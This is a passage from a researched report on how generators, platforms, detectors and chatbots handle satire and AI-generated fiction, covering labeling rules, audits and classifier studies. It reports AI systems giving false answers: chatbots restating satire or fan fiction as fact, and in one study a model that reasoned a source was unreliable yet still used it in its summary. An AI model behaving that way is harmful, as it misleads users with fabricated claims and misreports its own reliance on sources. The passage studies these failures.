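For satirists, the bigger objection is that Sora's rule required the target's permission, which blocks mockery while allowing flattery. Andrew Cuomo, another candidate for mayor of New York, could agree to appear in his own campaign ad, which used AI to show him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. But Vice President JD Vance was unlikely to give permission for the AI videos that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted portraying him as an oaf.

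OpenAI took a looser approach with ChatGPT's images, letting public figures opt out by filling out a form. Joanne Jang, then a senior employee, had written that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. That principle is reasonable, but the form still gives a veto to any politician who fills it out.

Google and Meta allowed more and relied partly on markers in the file. This lets satirists work and gives others a way to check what they made, but it doesn't satisfy people who object to being depicted at all. In July 2026, Meta's new generator, Muse Image, let users tag public accounts and draw on what those accounts had posted. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) reports that Meta withdrew the feature after three days of criticism from users and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Every Muse image had an invisible watermark,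 but the critics were worried about consent, not about mistaking the pictures for photographs.

Grok allows almost everything, which gives satirists the most freedom. But it gives everyone else the same freedom, and leaves the problem to the platforms and viewers who see the pictures later.

Markers can also put satire at risk. In their column about Sora 2, anlen and Cizek recall the warning in their earlier report, *Just Joking*, that automated moderation can remove or flag synthetic media without accounting for its context or intent. The report therefore argued for protecting satire, parody and other creative uses of deepfakes from such systems. A reliable watermark makes this mistake easier because it gives software a simple signal to act on. If a platform treated the watermark as evidence of wrongdoing, it would mostly catch people like the *Gull*'s editors, who had left the watermark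 in place.

The two writers also want markers that persist across platforms, and rules on using people's likenesses that "reflect nuance rather than binary toggles". They don't explain how a generator would apply such nuance, which is difficult with only a prompt to go on. The best existing option for satire seems to be allowing depictions of public figures with a visible watermark. People can then mock a politician without asking permission, and at least one warning is likely to remain when someone copies the work carelessly.

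## What do platforms do with satire and synthetic fiction?

Social networks decide whether viewers see the markers that a generator or satirist attaches. When the *Harbor Gull* uploads its clip of the mayor collecting coins from a park bench, the network can turn the file's metadata into a label or delete the metadata. When a stranger uploads a copy, the network can try to match it to the *Gull*'s post or treat it as new.

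The table compares four companies' rules. Each date is that of the page or announcement, and "current" means the page gives no clear date for the rule.

| | Meta | YouTube | TikTok | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satire | Harmless in general; a "Satire" rating for unclear cases (May 2024) | No stated exemption from AI disclosure (current) | Spoofs allowed, but not AI content that misleads on public matters (September 2025) | Altered media allowed if shared in "non-deceptive ways" (April 2025) |
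| Parody accounts | Not covered in its misinformation rules (current) | Not covered in its AI disclosure rules (current) | Must say so in the display name (September 2025) | Need a label, a word such as "parody" in the name and bio, and a different picture (April 2025) |
| Synthetic media | Users must disclose realistic video and audio, but not images (current) | Users must disclose realistic content; software also adds labels (May 2026) | Users must disclose with a label, caption, sticker or watermark (September 2025) | X may add a label (current) |
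| Copies | Fact-checkers' ratings spread to near-identical posts (2026) | Content Credentials in an upload trigger a label (May 2026) | An invisible watermark helps TikTok label reuploads (tests announced November 2025) | A note about an image can appear on other posts that use it (2023) |

### What the rules say about jokes

Meta's *Misinformation*, the policy page for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lists satire and exaggeration as examples of harmless untruth. Meta removes false claims only in a few categories, such as those likely to cause violence or keep people from voting. Outside the United States, it also considers fact-checkers' ratings. Nieman Lab reported in 2019 that Facebook had decided to exempt satire from fact-checking.

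According to Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, the current "Satire" rating covers only irony or exaggeration that "a reasonable user would not immediately understand to be satirical". Posts with this rating get a link to the fact-checker's article. The ratings "False", "Altered" and "Partly False" still reduce a post's reach, according to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*.

Fact-checkers also can't rate a synthetic picture "Altered" if it has a clear AI label, though they can still rate a false claim that accompanies it. If someone reposts the picture without the label, fact-checkers can rate the copy "Altered" but not the original, which is roughly what a satirist would want.

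TikTok's rules are harder to apply to satire. The guidelines that took effect in September 2025, attached to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), allow "humor or art, such as a spoof". But they ban AI content that misleads people about matters of public importance, even if it is labeled. Examples include fake footage from a real news source and a public figure commenting on issues they never addressed. The parody ad with Kamala Harris's cloned voice seems to fall under both rules. According to a May 2026 removal notice in the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), TikTok's ban on seriously harmful misinformation applies "no matter the intent of the person posting it", so a satirist couldn't rely on good intentions.

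ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same labeling duty and ban in its record *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement*, from a copy of the guidelines captured in September 2026.

YouTube's disclosure rule depends on whether a video looks real, not on whether it is funny. *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires disclosure for a realistic synthetic video of a real person being arrested, but not for one of someone riding a unicorn. A video version of Eliot Higgins's AI-generated pictures of Trump being arrested would therefore need a label, even if it was meant as a joke.

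X comes closest to judging the person who shares an item. X's *Authenticity* (2025) bans seriously misleading altered media that someone has "shared as authentic", but lets people share the same material in ways that don't deceive. By that standard, Christopher Kohls's labeled parody of Harris would be easier to defend than Elon Musk's copy, although Musk could point to his laughing emoji. X also says it may do nothing when it can't reliably tell whether something is misleading.

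X's rules for parody accounts are more mechanical. Since April 10, 2025, their names have had to start with a word such as "parody" or "fake". Social Media Today reports that this applies even to accounts that already have X's parody label. The requirement is clumsy but useful, because most screenshots of a post include the account name but not the bio, so they would usually keep the word "parody".

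However, the rule covers only accounts that depict someone else. The *Harbor Gull* imitates newspapers in general, so it could keep using its own name without the keyword.

### How often platforms label synthetic media

Several journalists have tested whether platforms detect AI content on their own. In an audit published in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169, or about a third. Pinterest labeled the highest share, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its in-app tool.

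For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. The table combines the results with IPTC's explanation of which generators' metadata each platform recognized.

| Platform | AI content labeled | Generators recognized or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Recognized Google and OpenAI, missed Meta |
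| Pinterest | 67% | Recognized OpenAI and Meta, missed Google |
| YouTube | About half | Recognized OpenAI, missed Meta |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Recognized some images from Meta |

LinkedIn and Pinterest probably did best because each could read the metadata of two of the three companies. Whether the *Gull*'s clip got a label would therefore depend partly on which generator its editors used. The device used for the upload also mattered.

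All the platforms except Instagram did better than in October. YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that, starting in May 2026, software would detect realistic AI content even when creators didn't disclose it, so YouTube's figure may have risen again since March.

A smaller test looked at what happens to the metadata. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated one video with Sora, checked that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials, so nobody who found the video there could use them to check where it came from. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", and viewers had to open the description to see this. One clip can't give a reliable success rate, but the same result on all eight platforms suggests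 that removing the metadata was normal at the time.

That result is hard to reconcile with TikTok's promise in May 2024 to attach Content Credentials to content on its service and keep them on downloaded files (TikTok, 2024). But the Post's clip came from Sora, so the test doesn't prove that TikTok broke this promise for videos made with its own tools.

These tests used fresh uploads because the testers knew those files were synthetic and could start with the generator's markers intact. A missing label was therefore clearly a failure somewhere in the system. But a reshared clip may have lost its metadata in a screen recording or on another network, so the results probably overstate how often platforms label copies. They may also understate how often platforms label honest originals, because a maker of labeled fiction can tick the disclosure box, and the Post's reporters left the default settings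 unchanged.

None of these audits directly tested whether labels remain when a post is reshared. To do that, testers would share a labeled post inside the platform, download it, record it from a screen and upload the copies from other accounts, counting the labels at each step.

Reporters have found individual cases in which labels did not stop people from treating a video as real. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, a republished *New York Times* article from late 2025, describes a TikTok video of a man who seems to cook biryani with gutter water. The video had a Sora watermark, and its creator said it was AI-generated. It spread widely on X and Facebook, where some accounts treated it as real and used it to denigrate Muslims in India. According to the article, platforms sometimes apply labels only after thousands or even millions of people have watched a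 video.

People also rarely open the labels they see. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Facebook displayed its "AI info" label more than 380 billion times in 29 days of October 2024, and users clicked or otherwise acted on it about 26 million times, or around seven times per 100,000 displays. Instagram's rate was similar. Many people may have understood the label without clicking, but very few saw any explanation behind it.

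### Finding the copies

*AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, describes the best-documented case of a platform failing to deal with a copy. In June 2025, a Facebook page that called itself a news source posted a video of ruined buildings, with text presenting it as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The video closely matched a TikTok video that the news agency AFP had identified as AI-generated.

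The Facebook post drew more than 700,000 views. Six people reported it, but Meta's software didn't send the reports to a human reviewer. On the day of the upload, other software put the post in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. Meta couldn't label the video automatically because its system for reading metadata worked only on still images, and the uploader hadn't disclosed that it was synthetic.

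Meta could still have added its "High Risk AI" label, which warns about realistic AI content that could seriously mislead people on an important subject. Only the company's policy staff can apply it, and they first looked at the video after the Board had taken the case. They decided that too much time had passed by then for a label to be worth adding. The Board ruled that Meta should have labeled the post and told it to use such labels far more often.

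The same thing could easily happen to a labeled sketch that somebody copied from TikTok to Facebook, although this case wasn't about satire and the Board doesn't say whether the TikTok video had a label. Meta extends a fact-checker's rating to identical and nearly identical posts, but the Board thought Meta might have missed this one because it defined "nearly identical" too narrowly.

The Board had raised the problem of copies before. In February 2024 it considered a real video of President Joe Biden and his granddaughter that someone had edited, without AI, to suggest inappropriate touching. It recommended that Meta label misleading media and put the same label on every identical copy. Meta responded by expanding its AI labels, which rely on metadata or on users' honesty. Those labels wouldn't have appeared on the Biden video, because nobody had used AI to make it. (Meta's separate "High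 Risk" label can cover ordinary editing, but policy staff have to apply that one too.)

TikTok already uses software to look for copies of videos it has banned. It is also adding an invisible watermark to videos made with its own tools and to uploads with Content Credentials, according to TikTok's *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). The watermark should help TikTok recognize these videos when somebody downloads and reposts them there. But only TikTok can read it, so it would not have helped with the videos of Putin and the spinning plane, which lost their TikTok labels when people reposted them on X.

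Matching software can detect a copy of the *Gull*'s clip, but it can't determine whether the new post is a lie, another joke or a fact-checker's explanation. Adding the original label to every copy would do little harm, but penalizing every copy would also punish the fact-checker.

### What a platform can tell people about a copy

A network that recognizes a copy could show where the earliest matching post came from. The neighborhood group would learn much more from "First posted by the *Harbor Gull*, a humor site" than from "AI-generated". The Oversight Board made a related recommendation that Meta clearly display Content Credentials wherever they are available, but these usually identify the tool rather than the account that first posted the joke.

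There seems to be no good evidence on how well showing the first post would work. Doing so could also mislead people, because each network can trace only its own uploads. The first copy on X may come from someone who took the video from TikTok and removed the caption, and naming that person as the source would make matters worse.

Platforms can also interrupt people just before they share something. When someone tries to share a post that fact-checkers have rated, Meta shows a pop-up with a fact-checker's article. It also notifies people who shared the post earlier. The March 2023 version of TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* describes prompts to reconsider sharing unverified claims about emergencies. When TikTok introduced such prompts in 2021, it said they had reduced sharing of flagged videos by 24 percent in a test. That is a substantial effect, but the figure is TikTok's own and is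 not about satire. X has begun showing a warning in the share menu too, according to MEXC's *X introduces new 'manipulated media' label to flag doctored images and videos* (2025), a reposted news story based partly on users' screenshots.

A prompt is useful only if it appears early, and it can't appear until somebody notices the problem. The Haifa video never got a rating, so nobody who shared it on Facebook would have seen Meta's pop-up. Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking program in 2025 and began replacing it with notes written by users, according to its *How fact-checking works*.

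User-written notes suit stolen satire well because contributors can identify the humor site where the story began and link to it. Since 2023, some contributors to X's Community Notes have also been able to write notes about images. Such a note then appears on other posts that contain a matching image, so one good note could, in principle, restore the context to many copies of a screenshot.

Notes often appear after much of the sharing has happened. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note reduced reposting by about 46 percent after it appeared, but by only about 12 percent over the post's whole life. Many posts never get a note, even when several people have requested one.

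A note harms satirists less than a bad rating from a fact-checker. Meta said in March 2025 that notes wouldn't reduce a post's distribution. A wrong note on the *Gull*'s page would be annoying, but it wouldn't hide the joke from the page's followers.

### What mistakes cost satirists

Requiring parody accounts to label themselves can spoil the joke. Before Musk bought Twitter, the company suspended the account BetosBlog, which posted dreamy fake diary entries in the style of the politician Beto O'Rourke. According to EFF's *Beto O’Rourke Parody Account Suspended Until It Adds the Word ‘Fake’*, the profile read only "On the road of life", which was part of the parody. Twitter restored the account after its owner added "fake" to the name.

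X's current rules would require still more. Wolters Kluwer's *Can Musk’s New X/Twitter Rules Be Reconciled with EU Copyright Law?* questions whether a platform should be able to impose such conditions on all parody and caricature. The objection is strongest for jokes nobody could mistake for the real person. For a deadpan imitation, a marker in the account name seems justified even if it makes the name ugly, because it survives most screenshots.

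In 2024, Instagram mistakenly put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Photoshop. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info" (Lawler, *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*). Meta later moved the label on pictures that people had only edited with AI into a menu, according to My Mobile. This was fairer to photographers but made the information easier to miss. A comedian could face the same problem as the photographers if a platform labeled a whole sketch with real actors because an AI tool had cleaned up its sound.

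YouTube lets creators correct most automatic AI labels, but not if the file has Content Credentials showing that AI generated it or if YouTube's own tools made it. The company says a label doesn't affect a video's recommendations or its eligibility to earn money. But creators who repeatedly leave out a required disclosure can lose videos or their place in the program that pays them, so a satirist who keeps hiding the use of AI to protect a punchline risks losing the channel's income.

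When Meta announced that it would drop fact-checkers in the United States, *The Babylon Bee* published a list of 12 of its jokes that the fact-checkers had reviewed, including one about CNN's washing machine. The Western Journal's *With 'Fact-Checkers' On Their Way Out at Facebook* presents the list as evidence that the program had failed. However, the *Bee* chose the cases itself, and the list doesn't show how often Facebook reduced the *Bee*'s reach. Some of the checks may also have helped readers who had taken a joke seriously.

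Facebook's removals are harder to defend. NewsBusters, another conservative outlet, says in *Is Facebook FINALLY Developing Sense of Humor?* that Facebook censored a *Bee* story in which a senator wanted to weigh the judge Amy Coney Barrett against a duck to see if she was a witch. The joke comes from a Monty Python film, and hardly anyone could have taken it for news.

The Oversight Board reviewed a similar misreading in 2021. Facebook had removed a meme that mocked the Turkish government for both denying the Armenian genocide and saying the victims deserved it, because moderators treated the meme's words as hate speech. The Board overturned the removal and told Facebook to publish its exception for satire and give moderators a proper way to assess satirical posts.

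Some proposed remedies would make labeling mistakes more harmful. In the Haifa case, a few Board members wanted every "High Risk AI" label to come with reduced distribution or removal from recommendations. This would limit the spread of convincing fakes, but it would also reduce the audience for parody labeled by mistake. The Board stressed that misleading people is not, on its own, a legitimate reason to restrict AI-generated expression.

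According to AI CERTs, X suspends payments for 90 days to creators who post unlabeled AI videos of armed conflict, and can end them permanently for a repeat violation. AI CERTs describes satire as unaffected, but the rule as reported depends only on the video's subject and the missing label, so a satirist who posts an unlabeled AI video of an invented battle could still lose payments.

A TikTok rule could reward people for removing markers. To discourage users from reposting other people's work, TikTok keeps unedited clips with somebody else's watermark or logo out of its main feed. A person who reposts the *Gull*'s video with its logo still in the corner therefore risks losing most of the potential audience. Cropping out the logo may avoid detection, but it leaves later viewers with one less sign that the video is a joke.

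## Can detectors and chatbots tell fiction from deception?

Suppose people share 1,000 AI-generated clips in a day, 900 of them openly as fiction and 100 as fact. An AI detector that never made a mistake would flag all 1,000, so only 10 percent of its flags would be on deceptive clips. A platform that hid every flagged clip would hide nine clips shared as fiction for each deceptive one, and would still miss any sketch with human actors passed off as news.

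A satire classifier that always recognized the maker's intent would instead miss labeled fiction that was reshared as fact. Suppose 80 of the 100 clips shared as fact started out as labeled fiction, and people made the other 20 to deceive. The classifier would flag only the 20. Using both tools together wouldn't help with the 80, because the tools would classify them, like the 900 honest clips, as synthetic and intended as fiction.

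The 80 clips differ from the 900 only in how people now present them. To detect that difference, a system would need the caption, any other sign of what the sharer is claiming, and the original post. The *Harbor Gull*'s video of the mayor collecting coins from a park bench is a joke under the caption "The *Gull* strikes again" and a false report under "Happening right now on Elm Street". A caption like "Did anyone vote for this?" is harder to judge because it doesn't state that anything happened. Software could recognize the problem only by finding the *Gull*'s post and detecting that the new one omits the joke's source.

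### How reliable are AI detectors?

Real detectors make many mistakes even at their own task. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes more than 1,000 scans in early 2026 with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools quickly recognized a simple fake, a picture of two people laughing that the reporters had made with ChatGPT. ChatGPT itself didn't recognize the picture moments after generating it. The tools did worse on an invented seaside port, perhaps because some companies train their detectors mainly on faces, to catch fraud. Few tools could check video, and those had mixed results. The tools did better with audio.

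Overall, the detectors recognized real images more reliably than fake ones. Most missed real photographs edited with AI, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. That weakness matters for satire because satirists have long put real politicians into ridiculous scenes.

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a smaller test that focused more closely on edited pictures. The researchers took 15 authentic images related to the war between the United States and Iran and used AI to make two versions of each. One was lightly edited, with better lighting and a blurred background. The other was heavily altered to change what the picture showed, in one case by adding a missile hitting a ship. They then ran all 45 images through five detectors.

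| Detector | Real images called AI | Lightly edited images called AI | Heavily altered images called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | Unclear |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |

NewsGuard's count and percentage for Hive's results on the heavily altered images don't match. Each figure comes from only 15 images, so one more mistake would change it by about seven percentage points, but the differences between detectors are still large. Sightengine never flagged a real photograph but missed two-thirds of the serious alterations. AI or Not caught every serious alteration but also flagged most of the harmless ones.

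It isn't obvious how a detector should label a photograph that AI has lightly edited, because the file has changed but the picture still shows what happened. The companies evidently apply different standards, and in 35 of the 45 cases at least one tool disagreed with the others. Someone who checked a satirical photomontage with several tools could probably find a result that supported what they already thought.

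Together, the tools called real images AI-generated 13 percent of the time. NewsGuard considers this the more worrying kind of mistake. The *Times* found real images easier to identify, which is compatible with this error rate because the tools still judged 87 percent of real images correctly. Whether 87 percent is good enough depends on how many real pictures there are. In a feed with 900 real pictures and 100 synthetic ones, a 13 percent error rate would produce about 120 false alarms, more than the number of synthetic pictures.

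Resharing probably makes these errors more common. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing and compression can cause the software to misclassify a real picture as synthetic, and pictures go through both changes as people share them.

People can also use a detector's mistake to support a false claim. When rumors spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died or been badly hurt in an Iranian missile strike, he posted a video of himself drinking coffee. Users circulated a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9 percent probability that the video was AI-generated, and some claimed this proved he was dead. Blachez and colleagues report that the video was authentic, though a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background. These users presented a real video as fake, which is the reverse of resharing satire as fact.

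Companies that run generators can avoid some of this guesswork by checking for their own watermarks. In August 2026, shortly after new transparency rules took effect in California and the European Union, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for dedicated public detectors at 13 companies and ran 243 tests. Seven of the companies seemed to have none. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized every test image from the company's own generator.

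Even a reliable watermark check can give wrong answers if the software around it is faulty. In July 2026, Schenk reported in *Warning* that Google's chatbot Gemini repeated its result for the first file when asked to check several files in one chat for a SynthID watermark. It therefore reported a watermark in a real photograph uploaded after a synthetic one. Google fixed the problem that month. Before the fix, anyone who uploaded a comedian's camera footage and an AI imitation of it in the same chat would have been told that both were synthetic or that neither was.

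### How software learned to recognize satire

To build a satire classifier, researchers label articles as satire or news and use software to find patterns that distinguish the two. The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged articles that are satire) with recall (the share of all the satire that the software flags). A perfect score is 100 percent.

Early systems relied on features researchers chose by hand. *Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) summarizes one that Victoria Rubin and colleagues built in 2016 with 480 articles from *The Onion*, *The Beaverton*, *The New York Times* and *The Toronto Star*. It used punctuation, the kinds of words, and whether new names appeared near the end, where a satirist might put a last absurd detail. Its best F1 score was 87 percent.

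Stöckl got a much higher score with a simpler method and more data. The software counted words and pairs of words in 63,868 German articles. In a test on articles it hadn't seen, it wrongly flagged 11 of 11,892 news reports as satire and missed 42 of 882 satirical ones, for an F1 score of 96.9 percent.

Pictures help a little. Li, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues*, collected headlines and thumbnail images from 10,000 articles, 4,000 of them from satire sites. A model that used only the headlines was right 91.3 percent of the time, and one that used both headlines and images was right 93.8 percent of the time. The mistakes are instructive:

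- The model called a Politico report satire, possibly because the headline said that Tammy Duckworth "bursts into VP contention" and the model took "bursts" literally.
- It accepted a *Babylon Bee* story that the "alt-right" had welcomed Bernie Sanders as a member, which is funny only to people who know his politics.
- It rejected a true story about a cardboard cutout of Jeffrey Epstein in the stands at a soccer game.

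Human readers make the second and third mistakes too.

Li and colleagues also tried to detect satire by looking for signs of image editing, such as differences in compression between parts of a picture. This model was right 44.2 percent of the time, while calling every article news would have been right 60 percent of the time. They suggest it did poorly because pictures on the web have usually been saved several times, which hides the differences, and because serious news organizations also edit photographs.

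### Learning the outlet instead of the joke

Satire detectors' high scores can be misleading because researchers usually label articles by source, counting everything from *The Onion* as satire and everything from *The New York Times* as news. Software tested on such a collection can score well by recognizing the publisher instead of the satire.

Stöckl suspected this and trained the same kind of software to identify each article's publisher. It was right 98.4 percent of the time, even though Stöckl had removed bylines and other obvious marks of the source. Stöckl then retrained the satire classifier without articles from one newspaper and one satire site, and tested it on those two. The F1 score fell from 96.9 to 76.3 percent. The classifier missed a quarter of the satire, and more than a fifth of the articles it flagged were real news.

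*Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (McHardy, Adel and Klinger, 2019) describes a model that correctly classified a report from the German satire site *Der Postillon* but gave most of its attention to the letters "dpo". The site marks its reports with these letters to parody the news agency dpa, so the clue would be useless for detecting satire from any other site.

They tried to prevent this by training two classifiers on top of a shared network, one to recognize satire and the other to name the outlet. The training adjusted the shared network to help the first classifier and hinder the second. Afterward, the model gave weight to the report's subject, a series of murders, instead of "dpo". Its F1 score for satire fell only slightly, from 66.5 percent to 66.0.

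When McHardy and colleagues penalized the model more heavily for recognizing the outlet, the satire score dropped to 56.6 percent. Some clues apparently help identify both the outlet and the satire, which makes sense because a site's humor is part of its style. But the tests used the same 15 outlets as the training, so they don't show whether the method would help with an unfamiliar outlet. Both of the better versions also missed about half of the satire.

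Recognizing the outlet can be useful. If somebody copies a *Postillon* article word for word onto a fake news site, "dpo" is excellent evidence of where it came from. The method fails with paraphrases and with small or new satire sites like the *Gull*. Human readers are also least likely to recognize the source in those cases.

### What newer models can do

Most of these classifiers separate satire from real news, but a platform also needs to separate it from deception. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, tested ten fairly small language models on the titles of 20,000 Reddit posts, half satire and half misleading or manipulated content. The best model classified 87.6 percent of the titles correctly.

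The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. One of the models recognized 92 percent of the satire but only 83 percent of the fake news, so it mislabeled about one in six deceptive titles as satire. The most accurate model's mistakes were more evenly divided. It recognized slightly less of the satire and slightly more of the fake news. Chhetri and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to full articles or to other platforms.

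Jokes built on false claims are even harder. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) tested several older models on grading how satirical such comments were, and they chose the right level only 30 to 42 percent of the time. One model rated a sarcastic remark about a new "immunity booster" as barely satirical, apparently because the sarcasm was indirect.

Large language models can try to tell satire from news without special training, but they still do poorly when the text has little context. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from Romanian satire and news, with the names of people, places and organizations removed. GPT-5 mini scored 71.3 percent and GPT-6 Luna 68.1 percent, measured as the average of the F1 scores for satirical and factual sentences. An open model, Gemma 4 31B, improved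 from 70.2 to 78.3 percent after training on similar sentences.

Weaker models tended to mistake factual text for satire. An older version of Gemma labeled 76 percent of the factual sentences satirical. Another small model became less accurate when asked to reason step by step, because it began to treat everyday expressions as jokes.

The study's main purpose was to test models on sentences that mix Romanian with another language, and even GPT-6 Astra scored only 58.3 percent on these, slightly less than the older GPT-5. That comparison is weak evidence about the two models, because all 391 test items were variations on no more than 50 original sentences. The design of the task also partly explains the low scores. Smădu and colleagues removed people's names so that models wouldn't learn to associate particular people with satire, but this may also have removed some of the jokes. *The Onion*'s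 joke about John Bolton, for example, wouldn't work without his name.

Models do much better with a whole article, at least if they are large. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) let models search the web and then asked them to explain 500 articles from *The Onion* and 500 from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satire site. With the basic instructions, four small open models averaged about 2 out of 5 for identifying what an article was mocking, and they often described its invented characters and events as real.

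All four small models scored lower on the Australian articles than on the American ones, though one did so only slightly. They were also worse at identifying the type of unreliable narrator in the Australian articles, such as one who naively fails to see that anything is wrong. The models' greater familiarity with American satire could explain this, but so could differences in style or subject, because the study included only one site from each country. Another AI model did the scoring, and the human reviewers who checked a sample of it often disagreed with one another about the narrators.

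Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 4.1 and 4.5 for identifying the targets of 100 *Betoota* articles, mostly without searching. A lack of local knowledge therefore seems to be a problem mainly for small models. However, Gupta and colleagues told the models in advance that the articles were satirical, so these scores don't show how often the models would have recognized the satire unprompted.

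*FakeSpotter* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes software that estimates the risk that a text is viral misinformation from features such as emotional language and logical fallacies. The software also measures irony. A high irony score doesn't lower the risk estimate, but it raises a separate "caution index", which means the user should trust the estimate less. This is a sensible way to handle jokes because it leaves the judgment to the user, who can look for the source. The software examines only the text, so it would give the *Gull*'s article the same scores on the *Gull*'s website as on the website that stole it.

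### Comparing the caption and finding the original

Comparing a picture with its caption supplies some of the missing context. A common method uses a model trained to turn a picture and an accurate description of it into similar lists of numbers. If the lists for a picture and its caption are very different, the caption probably doesn't belong to the picture. This should catch a photograph of a flood above a story about a wildfire.

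Software that checks whether a picture matches the text is less useful for satire and synthetic fiction, because the picture and the claim were usually made up together. DramaAlert's caption said that an emotional support kangaroo had been refused entry to a plane, and the video showed a kangaroo at an airport gate. The stolen story about Trump's rally in Chicago described a huge crowd, which matched the crowd in the photograph of Live Aid, so software would have to recognize the concert to find the mistake.

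Comparison works better when the sharer has invented a new story for an old video. The Polish post about Putin said he was angry about lost territory, but in the video he was demanding an end to the war. Software that transcribed and translated the speech could have shown the difference.

Tracing an item to its first appearance is more promising. Software can reduce still frames from a video to short codes that change little when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. It can then search for earlier posts with similar codes, sort them by date, and read the caption, account name and label on the oldest one. Fact-checkers already do much of this by hand, as BN did for the Maithili wedding sketch. Blachez and colleagues report that ZeroGPT's chief executive advises journalists to combine his company's results with reverse image searches and the item's publication history.

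Unlike an AI detector, this method works for sketches with real actors. It also lets a platform respond usefully without proof that anyone is lying. In the example with 1,000 clips, if a search found the labeled originals of 60 of the 80 clips that had lost their context, the platform could show the original label on those 60 copies.

A search can find only what its index contains. The oldest copy it finds may not be the first, as with the video of the giant wave, and the only labeled version may be in a private group or on a deleted account. Even the first post may not be labeled. The video of an AI assistant at a job interview had no parody label, so Lead Stories had to ask its creator. A reverse image search also can't find the source of a joke that somebody has retold in different words.

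### Chatbots that repeat the joke

Chatbots that search the web can remove the context from satire, as Yangtse.com did with the story about Kim Jong Un. They find pages that seem to answer a question and restate the contents. The reader then sees a plain statement from what looks like a neutral assistant, without the masthead or the other jokes on the page.

In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) say in *The SMeL Test* that these answers apparently came from *Onion* articles and joking Reddit posts that Google's model had treated as fact. More than a year later, Google still wasn't showing AI Overviews for those questions. This prevents the same two mistakes from recurring but doesn't keep the model from treating other jokes as fact.

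A wrong answer would be harder to notice in a later example. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical Radio France segment as its source, according to Press Gazette's *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. Its link went to a YouTube video from *The Telegraph* instead, so a reader who followed it would have found no sign of the satire.

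The example comes from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The study looked at errors in general, so this one case can't show how often chatbots repeat satire.

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested a similar problem under controlled conditions. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters and had a language model write documents about them in various styles, each with a web address. One document about an invented disability agency imitated an encyclopedia article, and another was a short story, marked as coming from fanfiction.net, in which a worried mother recalls the agency's annual budget. The researchers told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and asked them for facts such as the budget.

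| Model | Repeated the fan fiction when it was the only source | Failed to give the encyclopedia's figure when the two disagreed | Used the fan fiction in a summary, despite having the encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The models correctly identified fan fiction as unreliable. When a better source contradicted it, three of the four nearly always used the better source. But the models had trouble answering "I don't know" when the story was the only source. In one case, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source", but its summary still included a grant program that only the story mentioned.

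This is a problem for satire because news outlets rarely report that something did not happen. They are unlikely to publish an article saying that the mayor has no plans to charge for benches, so a chatbot that searches for the story may find only the *Gull* and the sites that copied it. A fact-check gives the chatbot a source that contradicts the story, which is another reason to check jokes that most people understand.

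These stories were fan fiction rather than satire, and their budgets were much more believable than a diet of rocks. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and some of them treated the agencies as possibly fictional. Newer models may be better at declining to answer. But the results are consistent with those of the larger models that explained *Betoota* articles well, since a model can identify something as fiction and still use it as a source.

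### Asking a chatbot whether a video is real

People also use chatbots as detectors, often by asking X's chatbot Grok "is this real?" under a post. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested three chatbots on 20 Sora videos that illustrated false claims. They uploaded each video with and without its visible watermark and asked whether it was real and whether it was AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Failed with the watermark | Failed without it |
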